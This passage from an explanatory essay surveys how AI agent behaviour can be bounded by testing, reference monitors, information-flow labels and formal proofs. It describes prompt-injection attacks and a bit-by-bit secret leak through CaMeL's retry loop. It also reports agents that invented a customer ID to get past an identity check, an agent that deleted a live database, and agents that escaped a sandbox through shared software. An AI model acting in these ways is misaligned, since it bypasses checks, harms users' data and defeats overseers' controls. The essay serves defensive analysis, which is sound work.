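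Other recent work bounds an agent's behaviour over part of a trajectory. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes one such method, Agent Behavioral Contracts, which requires a rule to hold with probability at least $p$ over a window of $k$ steps, with confidence $1-\delta$. The method detected 5.2 to 6.8 "soft" violations per session that agents without contracts missed.

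Those figures show that the contracts detect many violations, but not how many they missed. The bound also requires many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a rule holds in at least 99% of windows, a tester needs 299 independent windows without a violation. Even then, a session of ten such windows could still contain a violation up to 10% of the time.

### When users, tools or attackers change

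Exchangeability fails when new requests differ systematically from old ones. During a snowstorm, for example, cancelled flights make up a far larger share of the booking agent's requests than of its past data. If one request in ten is of a new kind on which the agent's list is always wrong, and coverage on the rest stays at 95%, overall coverage falls to 85.5%.

Known changes in the mix of users are the easiest to correct for. If requests about cancelled flights become five times as common, the airline can give such requests in the old data more weight when it calculates the threshold. This works only if the right action for each kind of request stays the same and the old data include enough examples of each kind, so it can't help with entirely new kinds of request.

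A changed tool is harder to correct for because the same request can now lead to a different result. If a software update makes the search tool return prices without taxes, the model may be just as confident as before but wrong much more often. The old scores then no longer describe the system, so the airline has to collect new ones. Longer inputs can have a similar effect. In the arithmetic experiments, a slightly longer list made familiar steps harder.

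Attackers are an even worse problem. They choose their requests, so a low average failure rate on ordinary requests gives almost no protection against them. An agent that fails on one ordinary request in 100,000 may have a single weakness that testers almost never hit, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. If only one request in 1,000 comes from such an attacker, the overall failure rate is about 100 times the certified rate.

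Dependence over time also breaks exchangeability, as Pan and colleagues note for streams of operating data. An agent's memory can carry a mistake from one customer to the next, and one server fault can affect hundreds of requests in a row. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* lists estimation from dependent records and drift after release as open problems.

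Some methods give up exchangeability and adjust as they go. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error level after every request:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ sets the size of each adjustment, and $e_t$ is 1 if the list missed the right action and 0 otherwise. After a miss, the agent becomes more cautious. With a target of 5% and $\gamma = 0.01$, the average error rate over 10,000 requests must end up within one percentage point of the target, whatever the sequence of requests, including one that an attacker has chosen.

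This guarantee suits frequent errors that each do little harm. It permits a long run of errors during an attack as long as the agent is accurate or very cautious afterwards. It also requires someone to determine the right action soon after each request, but an airline, for example, may learn about a wrong cancellation only when the passenger reaches the airport.

### Agents that fail together

A common way to make an agent safer is to have a second one check its work. Suppose that two agents must both approve a cancellation, and each wrongly approves 1% of forbidden requests. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one forbidden request in 10,000. But if each is wrong with probability $q$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

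$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

A correlation of 0.1 raises the joint failure rate to 11 in 10,000. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 50 in 10,000, so the second agent halves the errors instead of removing 99% of them.

Agents that use the same model are likely to make correlated errors, because they learned from the same data and tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj as evidence of this. In the same experiments, agents in some hierarchies with a central coordinator broke more authorisation rules as the chain of delegation grew longer, even where they completed more of their tasks, so measuring completion alone can make a longer chain look better.

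Software engineers have met the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Using models from different companies should lower the correlation between agents' failures, but a confusing policy or an ambiguous request can still mislead all of them.

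Runs of the same task can agree just because the task is hard. To separate this effect from that of shared conditions, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* compared runs in METR's data that started close together with runs of the same task that started further apart. It found no clear excess agreement among the runs that started close together, but the test was weak and detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations.

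Whether independence matters depends on how a system combines its parts. If every part must work, there is a useful bound without it. With three layers of protection that each do their job with probability 99.9%, all three work with probability at least

$$1 - 3 \times 0.001 = 99.7\%,$$

however their failures are related. This is the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound that *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* uses to combine guarantees. The paper also gives an exact alternative, which multiplies the first layer's probability by the second's given that the first has worked, and so on. A tester must then measure the later layers under exactly those conditions.

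When a system has backups, so that one working part is enough, testing the parts separately can't show that the system is safer than its best part unless there is evidence about how their failures are related. Two checks that each miss 1% of forbidden cancellations may both miss the same 1%, so without that evidence the only safe bound on their joint failure rate is 1%. To certify a rate of one in 10,000, the airline would have to put about 30,000 forbidden requests through the complete system and see none approved, because testing each check on 300 requests and multiplying the results would assume that the checks fail independently.

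## Proofs that limit which actions an agent can take

Testing cannot show that an agent's worst failures are rare enough, but a proof can rule some of them out. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will always follow a rule such as a refund policy. Engineers therefore prove properties of the reference monitor, a much smaller program that checks each action before it runs.

Such proofs suit rules about particular actions, such as limits on payments, but they don't show that the agent does its job.

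### How a reference monitor decides

Reference monitors go back to James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. A monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes how a monitor for an agent intercepts each tool call, works out what state the call would lead to, and runs the call only if the policy allows that state.

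Suppose the airline gives its booking agent a refund tool. For each reservation, the state records the price paid $p$, the total refunded so far $r$, and a value $e$, which is 1 if the customer's cancellation qualifies for a refund and 0 otherwise. The transition rule for a refund of $a$ dollars is

$$\delta\big((p, r, e),\, a\big) = (p,\; r + a,\; e),$$

and the policy is the condition

$$\Phi_{\text{safe}}:\quad r \le e \times p.$$

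A customer who qualifies can get back at most the price of the ticket, and anyone else gets nothing.

The first customer paid $420 and cancelled five hours after booking.

1. The model proposes a refund of $420. The harness passes the call to the monitor before running it.
2. The monitor calculates the next state, in which $r = 420$.
3. Since $e = 1$, the limit is $420 and the condition holds. The monitor lets the tool run and stores the new state.

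The second customer paid $300 three days ago for a ticket that doesn't qualify, but tells the model that a supervisor has approved an exception, and the model proposes a $300 refund. In the next state $r$ would be 300, but the limit is zero because $e = 0$. The monitor therefore rejects the call, keeps the old state and returns an error. The agent can then explain the rule or transfer the customer to a person. The monitor would also reject a repeat of the first refund, because $r$ would rise to 840.

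*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* proves by induction that a monitor like this never lets the agent reach a forbidden state. At the start, nobody has received a refund, so the condition holds. The monitor allows an action only if the condition will hold in the next state, and refusing an action leaves the state unchanged, so the condition still holds after any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its proposals, so it applies even if an attacker controls the model completely.

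This argument is easy for such a simple monitor. It is harder to be sure that the running code matches the argument, and some recent monitors come with proofs written for the proof checker Lean. *Tether* (2026) describes one for agents that type commands into a terminal. Its proofs show, for example, that the order of the rules makes no difference and that a refused action leaves the stored state unchanged. *Agenra* (2026) also uses a core with Lean proofs, but ordinary Python code translates the policy for that core.

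A monitor can stop an action but can't make the agent take one. For example, it can block a second refund but can't ensure that the customer receives the first.

### Least privilege

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. The airline can apply it by building a refund tool that takes a reservation number and an amount but no account number, and always pays the original card. An attacker who takes over the model then cannot redirect the money.

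Permissions can also shrink during a task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that starts with a set of tools and withdraws some of them once the agent reads untrusted text. A booking agent could lose its refund tool when it opens a forwarded email, for example. Most forwarded emails are harmless, so this defence would also block refunds owed to some of the customers who send them.

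*Trident* (2026) describes a finer limit on an agent's actions. When an agent looks up a caterer in a company's trusted vendor records, a monitor permits one payment to the account in that record. A successful payment uses up the permission. If an injected email supplies a different account number, the payment fails because the number came from the email. The monitor therefore has to track the source of each value as well as the value itself.

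### Labels for trusted and secret data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program uses the data. One label records whether an attacker could have written the data (trusted or untrusted), and another records who may read it (in the simplest case, public or secret). A value computed from two others gets the stricter label of each kind:

$$\ell(z) = \ell(x) \sqcup \ell(y).$$

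If the booking agent combines a customer's private record, labelled trusted and secret, with a public web page, labelled untrusted, the result is labelled untrusted and secret. Tools that act on the world then check these labels. A payment tool can require a trusted account number, and a tool that emails outsiders can require public text.

Anything in a language model's context can influence anything it writes, so the safe choice is to give each output the combined label of everything the model has read. This makes labels spread very quickly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant summarising some emails for the user's manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the assistant has read that email, its context is untrusted and the policy blocks any email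 to an outside address, even one the user asked for.

Simon Willison's dual-model pattern, from 2023, reduces the risk that an agent will follow instructions hidden in untrusted text. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads that text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't call tools. If a customer forwards an email with a new travel date, the privileged model requests the date, the quarantined model extracts it, and ordinary software stores it in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to the search tool without reading its contents, so it never sees any instruction hidden in the email, such as one to issue a certificate.

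The attacker can still change the value itself by supplying a false date or, in a banking task, a false account number. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to deal with this. Its privileged model writes a program for the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at each tool call. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, instead keeps the usual loop of tool calls. It hides a tool's result in a variable only when showing it to the planning model would make the context's label stricter.

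### Leaks that labels can miss

Labels are easy to get wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter could leak a secret through a program branch it didn't run, a flaw familiar since the 1970s. In one such program, an agent has access to a secret bank balance, and the variables `tmp` and `rich` both start true and public.

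1. If the balance is above a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is true, it sets `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, it sends an email to the attacker.

With a high balance, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program skips step 2, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. With a low balance, step 2 makes `rich` false and no email goes out. The attacker learns which side of the threshold the balance is on, even though no secret value reached the email tool.

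One such answer reveals a single bit, but an agent that fails usually tries again, and the part of CaMeL that tracks labels doesn't cover its retry loop. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this loop to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time. Twenty bits are enough to identify a balance of up to about a million dollars to the nearest dollar.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A program can start a separate conversation, clear it, or run code that the model has written. The dual-model pattern is then one of many programs that can be written in the language, instead of a fixed design. Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference.

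Noninterference means that hidden inputs have no effect on visible results. Write $x \sim_n y$ if $x$ and $y$ look the same to an observer who can read only data with label $n$ or below. For a program $f$ without randomness, the property is

$$x \sim_n y \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \sim_n f(y).$$

If two customers differ only in a secret, an outsider must get the same public answer about both. This definition also covers prompt injection if "secret" is replaced with "untrusted". Results that the program labels as trusted stay the same whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted inputs.

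This version fails for a language model even when nothing leaks, because the model's output is partly random and two runs with the same input can give different answers. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time for one secret, it must also answer "yes" 80% of the time for the other.

Runs that never produce a result cause a further difficulty. A program may loop forever, or the interpreter may stop it for breaking a rule, and whether this happens can depend on a secret. Like most work on information flow, the theorem tolerates that leak. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the probabilities of each visible result for two secrets. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs don't finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a single set of probabilities $\omega$, with a total of at most 1, such that

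$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad\text{for every visible result } q.$$

Suppose an agent sends message A to 80% of VIPs and message B to the rest, but does the reverse for other customers. Then $\omega$ would have to be at least 0.8 for each message, a total of 1.6, so the theorem rules this program out. Now suppose the agent sends message A to half of all VIPs and never finishes for the other half, while other customers get A or B with equal probability. Then $\omega$ can be 0.5 for each message, a total of 1, so the theorem permits this program, although anyone who gets message B can infer that they aren't a VIP.

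The theorem also limits the size of such leaks. The statistical distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing, which in this example is $(0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25$. An agent that almost always finishes can leak almost nothing in a single run, and one that always finishes must have exactly the same probabilities for both secrets.

The proof uses an altered version of the language to find $\omega$. This version skips any computation and returns a dummy value as soon as the computation's label becomes invisible to the observer. The altered program can't depend on the secret, and it produces each visible result at least as often as the original. Garby and colleagues also proved that their interpreter, which serves as the agent's harness, matches the mathematical definition of the language, assuming that the model's replies follow the probabilities in the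 definition.

The theorem covers less than a company would want from a secure agent.

- It doesn't cover real outside services. The tools in the proof are functions inside the program that act on a simulated world.
- It relies on the developer to label each source of data correctly and to put checks on every sensitive tool.
- It doesn't show that an agent understands a request or completes it correctly.
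- It gives only partial protection when a program uses *endorsement*, an explicit command to treat untrusted data as trusted.

Endorsement is hard to avoid. If a customer asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to act on an account number that came from outside. A second theorem shows that endorsing such data can't cause secrets to leak, but it doesn't guarantee that the account number is right.

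### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an LLMbda agent, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times with each of nine attacks. Randori first practises its program on an artificial bank account. Errors from these attempts contain no real untrusted data, so Randori can safely learn from them. The table gives the results with GPT-5.2, including the researchers' own runs of CaMeL, some of which did not finish.

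| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 281 of 432 | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 96 of 135 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 70 of 233 | 231 of 231 |

Randori completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on. The test used only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are wide (±19 percentage points for Randori and ±27 for CaMeL) and the true difference could be much smaller. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, which suggests its low score here depends heavily on the tasks and settings.

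Much of Randori's advantage probably comes from endorsement. When Garby and colleagues removed it, the agent's score with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 36 to 30. Endorsement also allowed the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs across three models. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but could no longer complete the user's task even when the file had not been tampered with.

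The benchmark is a weak test of the labels. CaMeL resisted all but one attack even with its checks off, because separating the two models was usually enough. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the agent's program contained no step that the attacker could use. The attacks are also older than these defences and don't target their weaknesses, such as the leak through an unused branch, so the proofs are more informative about that leak than the success rates are.

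Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, though Garby and colleagues note that this result excludes two injections that those policies don't cover. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. A model that plans better can evidently complete some of the work that strict labels would otherwise block.

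Ordinary software can check each action very quickly. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* measured an average of 0.44 milliseconds for its logic solver, against about 15 seconds for a language model acting as judge. The solver's figure leaves out the time to translate the agent's output into logic, but including it probably wouldn't close the gap.

Refusing an agent's actions can be a bigger drawback than the extra computation needed to check them, because the agent may then fail to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with a second copy of the same model checking each action. The checker stopped up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. After a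 refusal, the agents often failed to find a permitted way to finish, or invented a customer's ID to get past the identity check.

This is weak evidence against reference monitors, because the checker was a prompted model and the harness ran the agent's last proposal anyway after three rejected attempts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) also cautions that the finding rests on a single study. But even with a perfect monitor, a company can't assume that an agent will recover well from a refusal.

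### When the monitor has only probabilities

A refund monitor can look up the price of a ticket, but no database records whether a file contains sensitive information. A company would instead use a classifier to estimate the probability that it does. The simplest approach is to block any file whose probability is above a threshold, but this ignores how small risks add up when an agent sends many files.

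Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the combined risk. Suppose that the booking agent wants to send three files to a hotel, with 2%, 3% and 5% chances of being sensitive. The chance that at least one is sensitive is at most

$$0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.10.$$

Adding the three files' risks of 2%, 3% and 5% gives 10%, which is an upper bound on the chance that at least one file is sensitive, however the risks are related. The chance is exactly 10% if no two files are ever sensitive together, $1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 9.7\%$ if the risks are independent, and 5% if they overlap completely. With a limit of 8%, the monitor would refuse to send all three files, although each one alone is within the limit.

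Whether failures are independent makes little difference here, but it matters much more when several things have to go wrong together, as with two agents that check the same cancellation. If an agent twice runs a tool that removes personal details, the tool may miss the same detail both times, so the researchers' method doesn't count the second run as added protection.

The monitor combines such rules over a whole trajectory by recording how each command passes sensitivity from one file to another. A copy is as sensitive as the original, and a merged file is sensitive if either source was. Calculating the exact worst-case risk requires a probability for every combination of facts, which means more than a million probabilities for 20 facts. The researchers therefore track probabilities only for single facts and pairs of facts, and prove that the resulting estimate is never lower than the exact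 worst case. If the estimate is below the company's limit, the true risk is too, provided the input probabilities are correct.

In tests on short trajectories from two agent benchmarks, this approximation caught every case in which the worst-case risk exceeded the limit. It took an average of 221 milliseconds on the first benchmark and 303 on the second. With a limit of 20%, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% of such cases on the first benchmark. The tests used randomly generated input probabilities and compared each decision with the exact worst case. The results show that the approximation is accurate, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

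The method is least useful on long tasks. If an agent sends 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper limit on the chance that at least one is sensitive reaches 100%. If the risks were independent, the chance would be about 64%. A monitor that has no information about how the risks are related will eventually refuse everything. The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the classifier fails, but an attacker who writes a file can word it to mislead the classifier.

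### What the proofs assume

A proof covers only the rule as written, so its guarantee depends on the policy being correct. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, its checks cut the success rate of attacks from over 44% to zero with both models tested. But on the travel tasks, they let one agent email the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named, because the policy didn't forbid it. In another case, the check was weaker than the policy clause it was derived from, and the agent created a calendar event that an attacker had planted.

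**The monitor must intercept every action.** The refund monitor is useless if the agent can bypass it by running a script that writes directly to the payments database. Many monitors check only the tool calls an agent declares. *AGATE* (2026) notes that a permitted call can start other processes or remote services whose effects the monitor can't observe. *Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor at the boundary of the isolated computer the agent runs on, where the monitor can hold each outgoing effect until it decides whether to allow it. The guarantee then holds only if there is no other way out of the isolated computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped through shared software they were allowed to use.

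**The labels are correct.** A trusted search tool can return text that an attacker wrote. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that supplies a wrong address to a monitor that follows its rules correctly. Software can also lose labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a piece of text. LLMbda's proof rules out that fault inside the language, but it can't detect a developer's mistake about which sources to trust.

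**The model of the state is accurate.** Suppose an employee refunds a customer by phone and the monitor's record still shows $r = 0$. The agent could refund the same ticket again, and the proof would still be valid, but for a state that no longer matches the bank account. Reading the payments database before each decision would prevent this. The opposite mistake is less costly. If the monitor allows a refund but the payment service fails, the monitor will record a payment that never happened and refuse a second attempt. *Agenra* counts such attempts against the limit because the payment may have gone through.

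An accurate model is much harder to build for agents that use a terminal. An airline can describe 13 booking tools by hand, but a coding agent can write a new script for every task. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model some commands by hand even in simple trajectories, and warn that attackers could exploit any command whose effects the model leaves out.

### Harm from permitted actions

A sequence of actions can break a rule even if each action is harmless alone. Suppose a company limits an agent's transfers to $500 a day, and the agent tries to make three of $200 in one day. A monitor that checks each transfer separately allows all three, but one that keeps a running total blocks the third, just as the refund monitor blocks a second refund. In a small test of such a limit with five models, *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* found that checks without memory were right only half the time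 for four of the models, while its own monitor made no errors.

Actions that are each permitted can also disclose too much in combination. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes an agent that makes a series of authorised calls and ends up putting internal salary data in a message to outsiders. Its defence carries the restrictions on the data through every step, much as labels do. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a calendar agent whose user had consented to share only a limited amount in total. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted. Checking each action against the user's purpose still left 20 failures. A monitor that tracked the total prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs.

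Defenders can therefore handle many harmful sequences by giving the monitor a memory. Pandey and colleagues prove that no amount of memory is enough for some others. For example, a scheduling assistant may be allowed to tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It might offer ten o'clock in a week when the user has an ordinary meeting, and eleven in an otherwise identical week when the same slot holds a confidential interview. Both times are free in both weeks, so each reply is acceptable by itself, but the choice between them reveals why the user is busy.

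This violates noninterference, which is a property of pairs of runs. Either run alone could have come from an assistant that leaks nothing, so a monitor that watches one run at a time and never stops an acceptable run can't stop either of them. When nine language models judged such runs step by step, eight never flagged a problem. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine detected the violation every time.

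The proof allows monitors that sometimes stop acceptable runs. LLMbda's labels work this way. Once the model has read why the user is busy, its replies count as secret, and a tool that accepts only public text refuses all of them, including the harmless ones. A company could also compare runs after the fact. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leaks in 80 runs, which supports an upper limit of 3.7% on the leak rate but doesn't rule leaks out.

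A simpler solution is to remove the reasons before the model reads the calendar. The assistant then can't favour eleven o'clock because of the interview, but it also can't leave its user a break afterwards.

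## Proofs about everything an agent brings about

A reference monitor can guarantee that the booking agent never refunds more than the fare, but not that the customer ends up on the right flight or gets a fair deal. Some researchers want proofs that cover these wider consequences, so that a company would know before running an agent that its overall effects would be acceptable.

A proof can only cover effects that someone has described mathematically. In 2026 AI made proofs much easier to write, but it has helped less with getting the descriptions right, which is the harder problem for an agent that deals with people.

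### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

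One way to write the claim, for an agent $\pi$, a set $\mathcal{W}$ of possible worlds, a specification $\varphi$ and a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$, is

$$\Pr\nolimits_w(\pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

The refund monitor is a small example with $\varepsilon = 0$. Its world contains only ticket records and a refund tool. Dalrymple and colleagues want a much larger world model, covering every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. If feasible, it should also allow for more than could really happen, as a precaution. The language model can stay a black box, because a plan that passes the verifier is acceptable however the model produced it.

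They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. By their scales, the τ-bench test of a booking agent ranks low.

| Component | A weak version | A strong version | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | A language model plays the customer (about 1) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | Judges' intuitions (1) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) | Hand-written conditions on the final database (about 3) |
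| Verifier (0 to 10) | Improvised tests (1) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9) | A standard set of tests (2) |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifiers at level 8 or above strong enough. They point out that testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the case for theory. However, building a bridge doesn't change the laws of mechanics, whereas an airline's customers will change their behaviour once they learn how its agent responds.

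### People in the world model

Nobody can predict exactly what a customer will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. The model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds in every case.

This works well for the refund limit, which holds whatever the customer types. It works badly for goals that depend on what the customer does. If the goal is that the customer flies on the new date, no agent can meet the specification, because the customer might stay at home. The airline could prove more by leaving that possibility out of the model, but it would then be relying on an assumption about people that the proof doesn't check.

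Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. But someone has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from observations, so the limits of statistical testing still apply.

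They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But people might not be able to check such a model, because the AI's knowledge could be spread across billions of numbers. An agent can also do serious damage with a poor picture of the world, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a live database.

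Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An airline that only tests its agent is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that next month's customers will resemble this month's. Still, that assumption may be easier to satisfy than those behind a full world model, because the airline doesn't have to work out why its customers behave as they do.

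### From guaranteed agents to verified software

ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on this proposal since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple led the programme at first, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it.

The programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs before anyone uses them. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that international agreement on this is now less likely to come in time. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

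It also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies would probably develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the programme would more likely than not have rejected every team that applied for the money. The programme ends in late 2027.

Other co-authors have also turned to software. Tegmark's foundation runs Signal Shot, a project to verify the protocols behind the messaging app Signal. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Clark Barrett is involved in &Truth, a company that plans to prove AI-generated software correct.

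This is narrower than the original ambition, though ARIA still hopes to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and clinical trials. ARIA also funds research on how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks its specification should allow. Starting with software makes sense, because it is much easier to state what a program should do than what an agent should do for people.

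### Undecidable in general, provable in particular

Some critics object that Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out such proofs. The theorem concerns any property that depends only on which function a program computes, and that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

A similar argument applies to refunds. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever refund more than the fare. Take any program that issues no refunds, and add a final line that refunds $1,000 on a $300 ticket. The new program refunds more than the fare exactly when the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

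The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can avoid the problem in several ways.

- **They can limit the number of states.** If fares and refunds are whole dollars up to $1,000, and a customer either qualifies for a refund or doesn't, a ticket has about two million possible states, and a computer can check them all.
- **They can reject whatever they can't prove.** The checker then turns away some harmless programs but never accepts a harmful one.
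- **They can ask for a proof along with the program.** Finding a proof may be impossible, but checking a finished one always ends.

Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to verifying a booking agent with fixed tools. It matters more for a coding agent, which can write and run any program.

The size of a language model is a more practical obstacle. Each pass through the model is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a computer could in principle check every input, but with 100,000 possible tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens can take $10^{5000}$ forms, which is too many to check. Engineers deal with very large systems by reasoning about a simpler, explicit model of them. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) points out that language-model agents lack such models.

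### What a specification can state

Some software has a specification that fits in a few lines. de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, describes an AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always recovers the original. For any data $d$ smaller than a gibibyte and any compression level $l$,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, l)) = d.$$

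The equation doesn't guarantee that the program compresses anything, because a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The new version of zlib also passed the library's test suite, which is better evidence that it works as intended.

The booking agent's goals are harder to state.

| Goal | What a specification can state | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is no larger than the fare | The exact rule, $r \le p$ | Whether the records are correct |
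| The customer agreed to the cancellation | The log contains a "yes" before the cancellation | Whether the customer understood the question |
| The customer reaches their destination on time | An exact place and time | Whether the model of weather, airports and the customer is correct |
| The agent treated the customer fairly | Substitutes, such as equal refunds for equal tickets | Whether the treatment was fair |

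The destination and fairness goals fail for different reasons. Anyone can check whether a passenger arrived in Denver by six o'clock, but no agent controls everything that determines whether that happens. Airline staff might disagree about what is fair even if they knew every fact about the case.

An exact substitute can make things worse. Suppose the airline defines fairness as giving the same refund to everyone with the same kind of ticket. The agent can satisfy this by refusing every exception, including one for a customer whose mother has just died. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute may match people's judgment in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the substitute.

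They discuss other options, each with a serious drawback. An AI could learn a specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data usually fit more than one set of preferences. A specification could use a neural network to recognise fairness, but the proof would then show only that the network classifies the agent's behaviour as fair. The airline could also set a stricter rule than it needs, such as sending every unusual request to a person, which would make the agent safer but less useful.

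Their own examples show that some tasks are easier to specify precisely than others. For an AI that translates code between programming languages, the specification is that both versions behave the same. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the goal without making it precise enough to prove.

### Errors in translation

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them before a verifier can use them. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck in their review of 38 studies. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Most of these errors are hard to notice because the result is still valid code.

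For example, the airline's policy allows a cancellation if "the airline cancelled the flight". A return ticket has at least two flights, and the policy doesn't specify whether one cancelled flight is enough. The translator has to choose, and the verifier will enforce a wrong choice as strictly as a right one. Even a translator that gets each rule right 95% of the time would get all 20 rules of a policy right only 36% of the time, if its errors were independent.

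The PDDL result comes from one benchmark, and newer models may well do better. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, mostly because each rests on one or two studies of a narrow subject. They finished their main search in May 2026, before the large verification projects of that autumn.

None of the reviewed approaches combines all five properties a company would want: a verifier that never approves an unsafe plan, never rejects a safe one and can handle large systems; a specification that keeps its intended meaning; and an agent that still gets its work done.

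### Three layers of promises

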